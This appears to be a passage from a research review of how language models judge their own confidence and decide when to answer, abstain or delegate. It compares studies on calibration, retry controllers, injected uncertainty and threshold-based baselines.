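Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. In most other cases, the model would have done better by always answering or always delegating, partly because its threshold for delegating was misplaced. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering, and some models delegated too rarely even when their teammate had made no mistakes. The earlier report found a bias towards delegating in Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Similar biases appeared when there was no teammate and a model could only answer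 or pass, so a poor estimate of the teammate's ability is unlikely to be the cause.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists distinguish *monitoring*, which is assessing one's own knowledge, from *control*, which is using that assessment to guide behaviour. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found some monitoring but little control in nine models. The models rated their chance of solving a problem before they started and again after they answered. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models didn't consistently spend more reasoning on the problems they doubted.

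Cao and colleagues used a small classifier, separate from the model, to decide whether to accept an answer or have the model try again. They fitted it to the two ratings on 100 marked problems. A further step chose among the attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the cost per problem rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem cost $1.42 per problem and reached only 53.7%.

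It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from confidence. When the model tried again, it also saw its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, which it wouldn't see in independent attempts. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full system scored 47.0%, a version that retried at random scored 45.7%, and a single attempt scored 44.0%. With so few problems, these differences could be due to chance.

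Accuracy improved most on low-confidence problems, rising from 16% to 42%, but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones. About a third of the high-confidence answers were wrong, and the controller could not detect these errors.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) reports that models respond to injected doubt but can't produce doubt at the right moment themselves. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems and stated their confidence after every step. At the first mistaken step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated correct steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

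Theron then replaced the confidence figure at the mistaken step with 10% and let the model continue. The model corrected itself 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95%. The same change after a correct step lowered the share of problems the model solved by up to 22.8 points. An outside monitor that lowered confidence figures would therefore have to identify mistaken steps fairly accurately to help.

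These models had no special training in long reasoning, and they rated each step as they wrote it. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma rejected about a third of its wrong answers when given them again after finishing. A model may be able to detect errors in a completed answer that it can't report while writing.

In Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment, models similarly followed inserted sentences that expressed confidence or doubt. The sentences shifted tool use by 53 to 70 percentage points in two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, which was more than in the nine open models. When the open models changed their decisions, the new decisions suited their actual ability barely more often than chance. However, the experimenters had inserted the sentences without regard to ability, so a model that always followed them would have done no better.

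### How policies differ between models

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 20 models on 524 items in six areas, such as learning made-up words and judging magnitudes. In five of the areas, the model chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so 0 means the model withdrew both equally often, and 100 points means it withdrew every wrong answer and no right ones.

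Five models, including four Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it got every item right in four areas. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average difference between the two rates, at 39.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was −1.0. But on AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to decline about half of the questions it would have got wrong. A model's willingness to abstain in one test is therefore a poor guide to whether it will abstain in another.

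Cacioli reports that the most accurate models tended to be the worst at selective prediction. Accurate models make few errors, so the scores are too noisy to rely on that ranking. Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 points in one area where it got only two of 88 items wrong (97.7% accuracy). Without that area, its average falls to 26.

The sixth area shows why a model's behaviour should be compared with the optimal rule. A right answer earned full credit, a right answer after a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Because a hint could never earn more than half credit, a model should answer directly whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the items directly, which Cacioli classes as a failure to regulate itself, but its score of 0.91 suggests that answering directly was the best choice on nearly every item.

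Prompting can give a model a more explicit rule for when to answer. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the information a question requires, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average reached a threshold. When eleven models took the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with a threshold of 0.9, the share of questions they answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and they answered 87.6% of the questions. If they had skipped the same number of questions but chosen only ones they would have answered wrongly, that share would have fallen below 1%.

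About 69% of the abstentions withheld an answer that would have been right. The method gave up about two correct answers for every error it removed, so it helps only if the penalty λ is above 2. At λ = 9, where a threshold of 0.9 would be optimal, the models would have scored slightly worse than if they had abstained on every question. Şenol compared the method only with prompts that forced an answer. A threshold on ordinary stated confidence might have done as well with one model call instead of three.

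### What the comparison system should be given

An external threshold can remove part of a model's shortfall without any new signal. In the results from Wang and colleagues, it raised GPT-5-nano's score on hard questions from −0.69 to almost 0 with no training. Researchers testing built-in designs should account for this, because a system trained to act on its confidence may outperform an ordinary model left to its own decisions only because the ordinary model has a poor decision rule.

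The baseline should therefore use its best available confidence score, recalibrated on the same marked answers that the built-in system used, and answer only when that score exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Researchers should recalibrate the built-in system's score and apply the threshold in the same way, so that any remaining difference comes from the quality of the signals or the answers. They can report each system's own decisions separately. They should also include a system that always abstains, because it beats many models when the penalty for wrong answers is high.

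In Moon's figures, the external threshold closed about a third of the gap between the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line and perfect selection at t = 0.5, and about 4% of it at t = 0.75. Without that line, the models' own decisions at 0.75 scored 0.06 to 0.27 lower than always abstaining, so almost any built-in signal would have looked valuable by comparison.
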